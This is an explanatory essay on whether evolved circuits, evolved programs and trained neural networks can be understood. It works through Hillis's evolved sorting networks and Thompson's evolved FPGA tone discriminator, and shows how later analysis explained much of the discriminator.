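# Can evolved and learned systems be understood? Pessimistic claims from evolved circuits to large language models, and what later analysis found

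## What was claimed, and what it means to understand a system nobody designed

Most machines have designers who can say what each part is for. Since the 1990s, engineers have also made electronic circuits, computer programs and neural networks by setting up an automatic search or learning process, deciding how to score its products, and keeping whatever scores well. A self-complexifying system is one whose structure comes from such a process, with no designer specifying it part by part. Many of these systems work well, but their makers have often reported that they could not explain how. Large language models are now made in the same general way, so it matters whether those reports were right, and whether the difficulty came from the systems or from the tools and patience of the people studying them.

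### How search and training build a system

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good designs by repeatedly varying candidates at random and keeping those that score best on a test. A design's score is called its fitness. Suppose a design is a string of eight bits and its fitness is the number of ones in it, so 01100100 has fitness 3. A mutation flips one bit at random. If it flips the fifth bit, the result is 01101100, which has fitness 4, and the algorithm keeps it. If the next mutation flips the second bit, fitness drops back to 3 and the algorithm discards the change. Starting from 01100100, this loop needs about 18 mutations on average to reach 11111111, one of 256 possible strings, even though it contains no explanation of why ones are good.

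Real applications are larger, and the string describes something to be built. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) gives the usual population as 100 to 1,000 or more candidates, and distinguishes the genotype (the coded description that mutates) from the phenotype (the thing built from that description, which is tested). Many algorithms also combine parts of two good parents' genotypes. If the bits set the wiring of a chip, the phenotype is a working circuit and the fitness is a measurement of what the circuit does. The algorithm uses only that measurement, so it can run without any explanation of the wiring.

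Gradient training, the usual way to make a neural network, calculates how to change the network instead of guessing blindly. A network multiplies signals by adjustable numbers called weights. In the smallest possible case, a single weight w multiplies the input. For an input of 2 the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error, or loss, is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to w as 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w will lower the loss. Subtracting a tenth of the slope moves w to 2.6, where the loss is only 0.64. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to find this slope for every weight in a large network at once, and training repeats the step over many examples. Gradient training needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. A bit can only be 0 or 1, so the loss has no slope with respect to it, which is one reason to evolve bit strings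 instead.

People write the procedure that produces an evolved or learned system, but they don't write the system itself. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) makes the same distinction. Students in a first course often program backpropagation themselves, so training is not mysterious, but the trained network is opaque. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain networks by their internal computations, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

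### Three claims that writers run together

General statements about evolved and learning machines, from 1950 onwards, include three different kinds of claim. "I do not know how it works" describes what one person knew at one time. "Nobody needs to know" is a judgement about purposes, and can be true even of a system that anyone could easily explain. "It cannot be known" predicts that every future attempt to understand the system will fail, so it needs far more support than the other two.

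The admission of ignorance is the oldest of these claims. Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced the imitation game, proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. The machine's teacher, he wrote, "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computation, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. But he did not expect the ignorance to be total. He thought an experimenter could outpace natural evolution partly because someone who "can trace a cause for some weakness" can probably think of a mutation to cure it. Tracing such a cause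 requires some knowledge of what is happening inside the machine.

Sims concluded that evolution "does not require human understanding of the specific process involved". His program, written while he worked at the computer company Thinking Machines, showed the user a grid of pictures, each computed from a formula built out of functions such as sine, logarithm, blur and random noise. The user picked favourites, and the program bred mutated formulas from them. Interesting images often took 10 to 40 generations. Sims repeated the point in a 1992 abstract, which said that users could search through possible equations without having to design them "or even understand them".

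The formulas could still be inspected. Sims remarked that users "usually stop attempting to understand" why a formula gives the picture it does, but he printed the formulas in an appendix for anyone interested, except for one he had evolved before he finished the program for saving them. He also suggested altering evolved formulas by hand to animate the images. His users had no reason to keep trying to understand a formula once they had a picture they liked. It would be harder to defend giving up on understanding a system that steers a vehicle, where a hidden fault could cause an accident.

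The obvious source for the claim that such systems are impossible to understand is the writer Kevin Kelly, whose *Out of Control* (1994) popularised the idea that engineers would grow complex systems instead of designing them. Kelly lists "Nonunderstandable" under the heading "Apparent Disadvantages of Swarm Systems". He writes that people understand clockwork, but that nonlinear webs of causes are "unadulterated mysteries" and the trigger of a particular event in one is "essentially unknowable". He then makes a different claim, that nobody needs to know exactly how a tomato cell works to grow or improve tomatoes, though he concedes at the end of the entry that "understanding would sure help".

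Kelly's argument for the impossibility is that causes in a web run in circles (A causes B and B causes A), so credit for an event spreads through the whole web. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a thermostat and a heater also cause each other's states, and engineers describe the pair completely with two equations solved together. The point about credit is partly right. If two switches in series must both be closed for a lamp to light, the question of what percentage of the light is due to each has no answer. But someone who knows the wiring still understands the circuit completely.

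A second passage in the same book makes a stronger claim than its own details support. It concerns a formula that the computer scientist John Koza evolved to tell apart points on two intertwined spirals. *Out of Control* prints the formula and calls it "incomprehensible", but a few sentences later reports that Koza eventually traced how it tackled the problem. (Koza's own view, that simplicity is a human taste which nature does not share, is again a claim about need.) Kelly's retrospective, The Technium's *Still Out of Control* (2021, updated in May 2026), does not retract or soften his general thesis, and calls neural nets "the prime example" of the systems he had in mind. It adds that people still do not understand most of what they did not understand in 1994, but the items it lists are theoretical, such as how to build systems that raise their own complexity or how to measure complexity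 at all, rather than failures to explain a particular machine.

A generation earlier, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had made a more careful claim in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He discussed draughts programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He granted that people might, in principle, be able to comprehend the behaviour of any machine they could build "sooner or later". But he worried that comprehension might take years or generations, and that criticism of a machine would do no good if it came after the machine had finished the job. Operators who understood a machine too late would be about as helpless as if they had never understood it, even though it was always possible to understand.

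The strongest claim was rarer than later retellings suggest. Of these four writers, only Kelly said that something could not be known, and he meant the trigger of a particular event. Philosophers who came close to the claim have tended to pose it as a question. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes Alvarado and Humphreys asking in 2017 whether some of the representations in opaque systems "are permanently unknowable". The most famous remarks of the 1990s concern single artefacts, such as Danny Hillis's evolved sorting programs and Adrian Thompson's evolved tone discriminator, and only a close look at each artefact can show which of the three claims its maker could justify.

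### Four questions to ask of any system

Part of the confusion comes from the word "understand", which covers several achievements that do not always arrive together. Four questions pull them apart:

1. Can anyone observe the parts?
2. Can anyone establish a particular property of the system, such as correctness or stability?
3. Can anyone find each part's causal role?
4. Is there an account of why the whole works that is shorter than the system itself?

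Anyone who holds a neural network's weights can nearly always observe what happens inside it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers have every weight and can compute any internal activity, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They add that neither they nor anyone they know feels they grasp how such a network works. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) similarly describes these networks as mathematically "fully transparent", but says people lack an intelligible reading of the mathematics. The common phrase "black box" is misleading here, because the network's contents are visible but hard to interpret.

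People can establish what a system does without knowing how it works. A circuit with eight binary inputs and no memory has 256 input patterns, so a technician can prove it correct by trying them all, without learning why it is correct. Nobody could test every path through a large program in any human timescale. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept this for big simulations but argue that scientists may still trust the results on other grounds: verification and validation, checks of robustness, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. These grounds give scientists good reason to believe an output, but they do not explain the program, and Durán and Formanek do not claim that they do. Barez and colleagues ask whether anyone would still need to study the insides of AI systems if their safety could be guaranteed by other means. They report no agreement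 on whether such guarantees will ever be possible, and expect internal analysis to stay indispensable in the near term because it can catch failures that tests of behaviour miss.

To find a part's causal role, a researcher typically disables it (a lesion, or ablation) and observes what the system can no longer do. The researcher must first decide what the parts are, and the units on the wiring diagram may be the wrong choice. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, notes that many deep networks learn representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual weights, so a complete list of what each weight does could miss what is worth knowing. Barez and colleagues also warn that several different mechanisms can fit the same causal observations, and that labels for parts reflect the choices of the people who apply them.

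The demand for a shorter account is the hardest to meet, and it is closest to what people usually mean by understanding something. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate it with games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly compact way to judge how good a position is in Go. They also propose a demanding test, which is to describe a trained network well enough that a programmer could write it directly, without training it. They doubt that such a description exists for tasks such as recognising everyday objects, because the knowledge involved consists of many particular facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones, but no general principle produces all these facts.

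That argument is sound about size, but a system that resists compression can still be understood. A telephone directory is hard to compress but easy to understand, because the rule for looking up a name fits in a sentence and the rest is data. The same would be true of a network that stored millions of facts by one intelligible method. A network would be harder to understand if its method, with the facts set aside, were still as long as the network. Any short account also leaves things out. Barez and colleagues describe the step from a network to a human-readable causal model as inherently lossy, and say it remains unclear how much is lost. A short account therefore needs a figure for how much of the network's behaviour it covers.

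### Contingent and fundamental opacity

When investigators cannot answer one of the four questions, the reason may lie with them or with the system. Opacity, the failure to understand a system, is contingent if better tools, access, effort or design could remove it, and fundamental if it would remain regardless of tools or effort.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys drew a similar but stricter distinction for computer simulations. In the definitions that Durán and Formanek quote, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its relevant elements, and essentially opaque if it is impossible, "given the nature of X", for the person X to know them all. Durán and Formanek take the impossibility to be practical, because human beings have limited time and limited minds and cannot survey billions of steps. Somebody who knows the hardware can justify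 every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody can do so for a climate model, including the people who wrote it. By this standard most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, including plenty of hand-written software, so the standard does not single out evolved or learned systems. Understanding a system also does not normally require knowing every step.

What is practically impossible to understand also depends on the techniques available and on how a system is designed. Zednik observes that techniques that help people use their time and computing power more efficiently "reduce the scope of the impossible", but allows that some systems may stay opaque even with the best techniques. Durán and Formanek report Julian Newman's view that well-architected software is not opaque at all, because its modular structure helps people find and correct errors. They think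 he goes too far, since good engineering deliberately hides detail from one level of a system to the next.

The best evidence that opacity is contingent is a later analyst's success in taking the same artefact, unaltered, and answering a question its maker could not. Rerunning the search under different rules and getting a readable result is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the opacity was avoidable, and the original may be as obscure as before. If nobody ever tried to explain an artefact, as with most of Sims's pictures, the lack of an explanation is no evidence either way.

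Fundamental opacity is much harder to support, because failed attempts to understand a system, however many, fit both hypotheses. Supporting it would require an argument about the system itself, ideally a proof that no account below a certain length could reproduce its behaviour to a stated accuracy. Formal limits of this general kind exist, but a theorem about programs in general need not apply to a particular circuit. Lillicrap and Kording suggested in 2019 that researchers might start looking for proofs that nobody can meaningfully understand a network trained on a complex task. They also raised the possibility that humans will never understand such a network but some future superhuman machine might. Opacity would then be fundamental for humans and contingent for the machine, so anyone who claims that a system cannot be understood has to specify who cannot understand it.

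## Hillis's evolved sorting programs

Danny Hillis made one of the most quoted suggestions that an evolved program might have no explanation at all. Hillis, a computer scientist, co-founded Thinking Machines and designed its Connection Machine, which had 65,536 simple processors working in parallel. Around 1990 he used the machine to evolve methods of sorting numbers. He published an evolved sorting network, but his remarks about inexplicable programs seem to concern a different kind of result.

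### The 1990 experiment

A sorting network is a list of steps for sorting numbers, and the list stays the same whatever the numbers are. It can be drawn as a set of horizontal lines, each carrying one number from left to right. Each step, called an "exchange", links two lines, compares their numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The network is correct if it sorts every possible input. A network with fewer exchanges needs less hardware to build or less computation to run.

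In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) chose networks with 16 inputs because people had worked on them for years and had repeatedly been wrong about the limit. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a general method that needed 65 exchanges, and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others reached 63 in 1964. Shapiro reached 62 in 1969, and later that year Green reached 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

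Each of Hillis's genotypes had 60 positions, each with two coded exchanges. A coded exchange was a pair of four-bit numbers naming two of the 16 lines. If the two codes at a position agreed, the network got one exchange there, and if they differed it got both, so a network could have from 60 to 120 exchanges. Hillis wanted evolution to be able to pass through longer networks because it may be easier to shorten a working network than to repair a short one that doesn't work. Most of the best human designs began with the same 32 exchanges, so he put those into every starting network and filled in the rest at random.

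Hillis measured a network's fitness as the share of a random sample of inputs that it sorted correctly. The fitter half of the population bred, with mates chosen from nearby on a two-dimensional grid. He ran populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. The best network had 65 exchanges, which only equalled the 1962 method.

Hillis found two causes for the poor result. The population got stuck on reasonable solutions that had to get worse before they could improve. Also, after a few generations nearly every surviving network passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer separated good networks from mediocre ones.

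To fix this, Hillis evolved the tests as well. A second population, the "parasites", lived on the same grid, and each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test inputs. A parasite scored a point for every input that the network at its location failed to sort, while the network scored by sorting them. If a flawed design spread, parasites that exposed its flaw spread after it, and the design lost its advantage. Runs with parasites kept improving even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network they produced had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's.

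### What Hillis said he could not explain

In *Close to the Singularity* (1995), Hillis described evolving programs from random sequences of computer instructions. The computer kept the 10 per cent that came closest to putting words in alphabetical order, bred them by exchanging their subroutines, and repeated this for many generations. Hillis said the final program alphabetised perfectly and was far more efficient than anything he could write by hand, but that he was "unable to tell you how it works". The 1990 paper does not describe its networks as hard to understand.

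In 1995 Hillis had said only that he did not understand the evolved sorting programs. In an interview recorded in October 2016, Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, he raised the possibility that nobody could, though he did not claim to know this. He said he could see every line of the programs but could not tell a story that explained why those instructions should sort numbers. He added that such a thing "may not be understandable", in the sense that there may be no story to tell. People understand things by turning them into causes and effects, and he thought this might work mostly for things that are simple, engineered or social.

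It is not entirely clear which programs Hillis meant. In another part of the interview, Web of Stories' *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, he said that "those sorting programs" got much better once he co-evolved the test cases, which describes the 1990 experiment. A sorting network is also easy to write as a program, with one compare-and-swap on each line. But the 1995 programs started as random instructions and had subroutines, while the 1990 networks had no subroutines and started with 32 exchanges borrowed from human designs. Hillis most likely did both kinds of experiment and later talked about them together.

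Hillis printed the 61-exchange network as a diagram, so anyone can study it. But he does not appear to have released the evolved instruction sequences, and nobody else seems to have analyzed them. The claim about them therefore rests on one person's failure to explain them, which is weak evidence that they had no explanation.

In a 2016 essay, the Long Now Foundation's *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, Hillis gave a reason for expecting such failures. Engineers give each component of a machine a job, so it makes sense to ask what a component is for. Evolved programs are not built this way, so the idea that a line of one has a specific purpose is "probably ill-formed". This is a fair warning about the word "purpose", but it does not rule out finding a line's causal role by deleting the line. The same essay mentions walking machines, evolved on the Connection Machine,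 that exploited a hardware rounding error unknown to the programmers. Somebody must have traced the machines' behavior to that error, even though the behavior was not designed for a purpose.

### Proving that a network sorts

A person can be certain that a sorting network works without an explanation of how it works. By the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every string of 0s and 1s will correctly sort any numbers. Hillis used this principle without proving it, but the proof is short.

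A network that sorts every string of 0s and 1s also sorts every list of numbers. To see why, suppose a network fails on some list, so that a larger number x comes out ahead of a smaller number y. Replace every number that is at least x with 1 and every smaller number with 0. This never reverses the order of two numbers, so each exchange sends the 0s and 1s where it sent the original numbers (if both are now 0, or both 1, a swap makes no difference). The 1 that replaced x therefore comes out ahead of the 0 that replaced y, which means the network also fails on a string of 0s and 1s.

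For example, a four-input network with lines numbered 1 to 4 can use five exchanges: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 1 with 3, 2 with 4, and 2 with 3. The table shows how all 16 possible strings of 0s and 1s move through this network.

| Inputs | After 1–2 and 3–4 | After 1–3 and 2–4 | After 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 0001, 0010 | 0001 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 0100, 1000 | 0100 | 0001 | 0001 |
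| 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 1100 | 1100 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 | 0101 | 0101 | 0011 |
| 0111, 1011 | 0111 | 0111 | 0111 |
| 1101, 1110 | 1101 | 0111 | 0111 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |

Every row ends in order, so the network sorts any four numbers. This network can also be explained step by step. The first two exchanges sort each half, the next two move the smallest number to the top and the largest to the bottom, and the last one puts the middle two in order. The table also shows the last exchange's precise causal role, because without it the network would fail on exactly four of the 16 strings.

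For 16 inputs the same proof takes 65,536 cases, which a computer can check easily. Part of the network can also be explained. In Green's network, the lines can be numbered from 0 to 15 in binary, and the 32 opening exchanges compare each line with the one whose number differs only in the first digit, then only in the second, and so on through all four digits. After these four rounds of eight exchanges, the smallest number must be on line 0000 and the largest on line 1111. Nor can any line hold a larger number than a line whose binary label has 1s in all the same places and others besides. Only 168 of the 65,536 strings of 0s and 1s satisfy this condition. If Hillis's 61-exchange network kept the opening he gave it, the other 29 exchanges, less than half of the network, only have to sort those 168 strings. Checking the strings proves that these exchanges work, but Hillis did not explain why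 they do.

The zero-one principle does not extend to programs in general. A program that counts the zeros in its input, writes that many 0s and fills the remaining places with 1s sorts every string of 0s and 1s, but it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The principle requires a fixed list of exchanges, and a program evolved from arbitrary instructions may not be one. Even if such a program only compared and moved its inputs, testing it exhaustively on 16 different numbers would mean trying about 21 trillion orders.

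Hillis said that he trusted his evolved program because he had tested it, and because it came from a line of hundreds of thousands of programs that had survived by doing the job. He thought people trust a human pilot, whose brain also evolved, for much the same reason. But his own 1990 experiment shows that a line of successful ancestors is only as reassuring as the tests they passed. Flawed networks survived for many generations because the tests rarely hit their flaws, and it took the parasites to find them.

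### Sorting code that people could explain

Later searches have produced sorting programs that people could read. The closest to what Hillis described comes from Rosin's *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018). Rosin's system, MAKESPEARE, changed programs at random and scored them on examples, with no built-in knowledge of sorting. Each program had 32 instructions in a language close to a processor's own. Each instruction combined one of 14 operations with one of 16 operands, which allows about 10^75 programs. A time limit ruled out slow methods. To sort 1,000 numbers, a program could jump backwards in its code only about 20,000 times, compared with two million in an easier version of the task.

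What emerged was comb sort, a method that programmers already knew. Comb sort compares numbers that are far apart in the list, swaps any that are in the wrong order, and repeats this with smaller and smaller gaps until it is comparing neighbours. That is the kind of story Hillis could not tell about his own programs. (Why comb sort is fast is another matter, and Rosin describes it only as "empirically fast".)

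The comparison with Hillis has limits, because Rosin was looking for methods with "readily interpreted results". Once a program was fully correct, MAKESPEARE gave it extra points for instructions that did nothing, which favored short, uncluttered solutions. Hillis's programs may have been much messier. Rosin's result shows that random search over low-level instructions can find sorting code with a simple explanation, but not that Hillis's code had one. Rosin released his code and data, so others can check his interpretation.

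DeepMind's AlphaDev, which Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, worked on much smaller programs. It learned by trial and reward to write routines one processor instruction at a time, including routines that sort three, four or five numbers. The LLVM project, which maintains widely used programming tools, added some of them to its C++ library. AlphaDev's routine for three numbers is one instruction shorter than the standard one, and its makers could explain why. The standard routine computes the smallest of A, B and C, but an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. The smaller of A and B is therefore the smallest of all three, and the program can leave C out. In this case people explained the exact code that the search produced, although a routine of fewer than 20 instructions is easy to explain.

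### The comparison with a worm

Hillis also cited the roundworm *C. elegans* to support his suggestion. In the Web of Stories interview, he said biologists know every nerve cell in the worm and how the cells connect, yet can't explain how it works. He was right that nobody had a complete explanation, but biologists had explained parts of the worm's behaviour long before. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie and colleagues killed chosen neurons with a laser and worked out which ones make the worm back away from a touch near its head. The wiring diagram also leaves out much of what biologists would need to know. It shows which of the 302 neurons connect, but not how strongly each connection acts, and it misses chemical signals that travel outside the connections. In a 2023 study, Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the neurons one by one and found that the responses often differed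 from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of such signals. Modellers have to estimate the missing values by fitting their models to data. A 2024 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence linked 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body and reproduced the worm's zigzag crawl towards an attractive target, but only after its makers had tuned the connection strengths to match recordings from real worms. Biologists may fail to explain the worm because they lack measurements. Hillis had every line of his programs, so missing data can't account for his failure to understand them. The worm is therefore weak support for the idea that his programs had no explanation.

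## Thompson's evolved tone discriminator

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit that tells a low tone from a high one. He could read every setting of the circuit, as Hillis could read every line of his sorting programs, but the settings did not describe everything that made it work. The circuit is probably the most famous evolved machine that "nobody understands", although Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis in 1999 that explained most of how it works.

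### The experiment

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip whose user sets its logic cells and wiring by loading a string of bits. His FPGA, the Xilinx XC6216, had 64 × 64 cells, and he evolved circuits in a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell could combine signals from up to three of its four neighbours in a logical function and send the result on. It could also pass on a neighbour's signal unchanged. Eighteen bits set each cell, so a genotype for the whole corner had 1,800 bits.

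In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson wanted a circuit that would hold its output at 5 volts for one of two square waves, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and at 0 volts for the other. The waves repeat every millisecond and every tenth of a millisecond, respectively. Each cell responds in less than five nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so even the shorter period is at least 20,000 times longer than a cell's response. An engineer would normally count the ticks of a clock, or add a resistor and a capacitor to set a delay. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a magazine feature on the work, Taubes compared the task to telling a year from a decade with only the second hand of a watch, without counting.

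Leaving out the clock also changed what kind of circuit could evolve. Transistors pass through a smooth range of voltages between off and on. In most digital chips, a clock gives them time to settle before the next step, so engineers can treat the chip as working in 0s and 1s. Without a clock, signals could travel around loops of cells at any voltage and with any timing the chip's physics allowed.

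Thompson started with 50 random genotypes and tested each one by loading it onto the real chip. The best genotype passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, and the top-ranked parent had on average twice as many offspring as those in the middle. Each new genotype had about 2.7 mutations.

In each test the chip received ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If A₁ is the sum of the five readings for 1 kHz and A₁₀ the sum for 10 kHz, then:

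fitness ∝ | A₁ / 30,730.746 − A₁₀ / 30,527.973 |

A circuit scored well if its average output differed between the two tones, and the absolute value in the formula meant that either tone could produce the higher output. The odd-looking divisors stopped a plain wire from input to output from scoring well. A square wave is high half the time whatever its frequency, so a wire should give the same average for both tones. But the integrator measured slightly different averages, and without the correction the population settled on plain wires and stopped improving. Thompson had also tried a cruder measure, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. Those runs failed because the measure did not reward small improvements.

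The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input, and by generation 1,100 its output stayed almost perfectly high for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz one. Later circuits produced waveforms that, Thompson wrote, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", but these gradually improved. By generation 2,800 the output was instead low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent testing circuits for five seconds each.

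To find which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which eliminated about half of the corner. A program then picked cells at random and clamped them, fixing their outputs at 0 or 1. If the circuit did worse, the program released the cell, and otherwise it left the clamp on. Only 32 cells remained unclamped. Researchers use the same idea when they lesion evolved neural networks.

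Some of those cells, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no path by which they could affect the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Clamping the grey cells in one corner caused only a few unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping one other grey cell, which had two working connections running across it, degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suggested that the grey cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

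The circuit also depended on temperature. At 31.2°C, the usual temperature of the chip during evolution, the output was steadily high for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and steadily low below 1.6 kHz. In between, it flickered, spending more time high as the frequency rose. Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Either change shifted this range enough to degrade the output slightly for one of the two tones. The circuit worked perfectly within the ten-degree range that the chip had experienced during evolution.

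The best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness when its design was moved to a different corner of the same chip. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Heat shifted the frequencies the tone discriminator could separate, and it performed worse on another chip of the same model. Taubes's claim that a few degrees of warming, or a change of chip, would stop Thompson's circuits working altogether is too strong for this circuit.

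### What people said in 1997

Most retellings go back to a *New Scientist* article of 15 November 1997, *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997), which quoted Thompson as saying "I don't have the faintest idea how it works". Thompson gave a practical reason for this. He needed to measure the voltages inside the working circuit, but the chip gave him access only to digital values. He guessed that the loops made delayed copies of the signal that interfered with the original.

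The article also reported a disagreement over whether it mattered that nobody could explain the circuit. Peter Thomson, who was evolving digital circuits at Napier University in Edinburgh, expected engineers in industry to distrust devices they could not explain. Inman Harvey, Thompson's colleague at Sussex, asked how acceptable such a circuit would be in a safety-critical system, and who could be sued if it failed. Pierre Marchal of the Swiss Centre for Electronics and Microtechnology said "I have no problem with this". He argued that nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either, and that this explained how Intel could make Pentium chips for a year before anyone noticed their bug. If an evolved circuit had a fault, he said, its makers could add a condition to the fitness test and evolve a better one. Harvey and Marchal agreed that exhaustive testing would have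 to assure safety, and that a chip's internal workings would not matter if it passed.

The Pentium fault is a poor example for Marchal's case. Intel's engineers could trace it to missing entries in a table and correct the design because they knew what the table was for. Re-evolving a circuit that nobody understands produces a replacement that is just as obscure. Testing is also harder than it sounds. Engineers can try every input to a small digital circuit with no memory, but an analogue circuit may also respond to temperature, supply voltage or age, which vary continuously.

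Two people at Sussex went beyond admitting ignorance and questioned whether evolved systems could be understood. Harvey told Taubes that with evolved robots "you can't analyze how they work". Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, wrote that finding out exactly how the tone discriminator worked "may well be impossible", because the circuit was hard to measure and existing software could not simulate it. He added that time spent on such analysis might be wasted if it ended in speculation. Both of his reasons are shortcomings of tools, so they support a claim of contingent rather than fundamental opacity. Layzell also thought electronics could gain a lot from knowing which physical properties evolution had used. A year later, he and Thompson published their analysis.

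### The 1999 analysis

Thompson and Layzell warned that an evolved system may have no clear functional decomposition, meaning a division into parts with separate functions. Instead of starting with what each part was for, they asked narrower questions, above all whether an engineer could rely on the circuit to keep working.

Their first clue was that the output was always either high or low, even while it flickered. This suggested that a digital description might fit at least part of the circuit. They assumed for the moment that every cell behaved as an ordinary logic gate, and redrew the configuration as a logic diagram with three parts, labelled A, B and C, and several loops.

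In many of the gates, one input alone could fix the output. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 whenever either input is 0. The diagram showed that when the circuit's input went high, it set off a cascade of such gates that cut every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds all switching in those parts stopped, and it did not resume until the input fell.

Part C contained a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals. While part B was still, the multiplexer selected its own output, which came back to it through an even number of inversions. The inversions cancelled out, so the loop could hold its value. The output of the whole circuit came from this loop.

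Thompson and Layzell then sent in single pulses and watched the output. The output changed only when the input fell. It went high after a short pulse and low after a long one. How long the gaps between pulses lasted made no difference, as long as each was at least 200 nanoseconds. The circuit was therefore responding to how long its input stayed high, and frequency mattered only because a slower wave has longer pulses. The table gives the times.

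| Event | Time in nanoseconds |
|---|---|
| One cell responds | under 5 |
| A signal goes round the loop in part C | about 9 |
| Parts A and B become still after the input goes high | under 20 |
| The output reaches the right level after the input falls | under 200 |
| The input stays high in each cycle of the 10 kHz tone | 50,000 |
| The input stays high in each cycle of the 1 kHz tone | 500,000 |

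These results made the circuit look stranger. Its output depended on the length of a pulse, but during the pulse nothing seemed to happen inside the circuit that could measure its length.

Thompson and Layzell checked this in several ways. The chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages inside it change, fell back to its resting level during the pulse. They also connected internal signals one at a time to an outside pin. This sometimes disturbed the circuit or stopped it working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart, and saw no activity. They worried that very brief spikes might be circulating unseen, but a detector they built from two spare cells caught none.

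A computer simulation never reproduced the circuit's behaviour, even with a wide range of delays and stray capacitances, but it confirmed that the circuit would become inactive within a few tens of nanoseconds. A version built from separate chips copied the way the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them. It did not work either, and it was also inactive during a pulse. Whatever measured the pulse was absent from the logic diagram, the simulation and the rebuilt circuit, so it had to be a physical property of the FPGA.

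Thompson and Layzell also examined the first circuit in the run that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should not have mattered, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

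They found similar oscillations inside part A of the final circuit, and this let them explain most of what it does:

1. While the input is high the circuit is still, but some physical quantity in the chip changes slowly.
2. When the input falls, part A starts to oscillate, and the way it starts depends on how far that quantity has changed.
3. Parts B and C turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation into a high or low output.
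4. The loop in part C then holds the output steady until the end of the next pulse.

Thompson and Layzell reproduced the behaviour of parts B and C in a simulation, which also explained the grey cells. Parts B and C depend on precise delays in the signals that reach them from part A, and every grey cell lies on or right next to the path of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the grey cells on the chip. Any function the grey cells had was to make fine adjustments to these delays.

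The analysis also gave engineers some grounds for trusting the circuit. Even a simple system with loops can run normally for a long time and then suddenly and permanently change its behaviour, which the brief tests used in evolution would not reveal. But this circuit's logic returns to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, so a problem is very unlikely to build up slowly in the loops. This argument covers only the logic, because the unknown quantity in the chip clearly survives the reset. However, the circuit still measured a pulse correctly when the previous one had ended only 200 nanoseconds earlier, which suggests that little carries over from one pulse to the next. These findings do not rule out failures caused by heat or ageing.

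### What stayed unexplained

Thompson and Layzell did not find what stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out circulating signals, heat from the chip's own activity, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. Their best guess was an unknown stray capacitance. Neighbouring conductors in a chip can hold a little charge even where no designer has put a capacitor. If that charge built up or leaked away slowly during the pulse, it would act as a timer.

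Their simulation had included stray capacitances and failed, so if the guess is right, they did not model the capacitance that matters. Three years later, Bird and Layzell still described the timing mechanism as "possibly parasitic capacitance" in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002).

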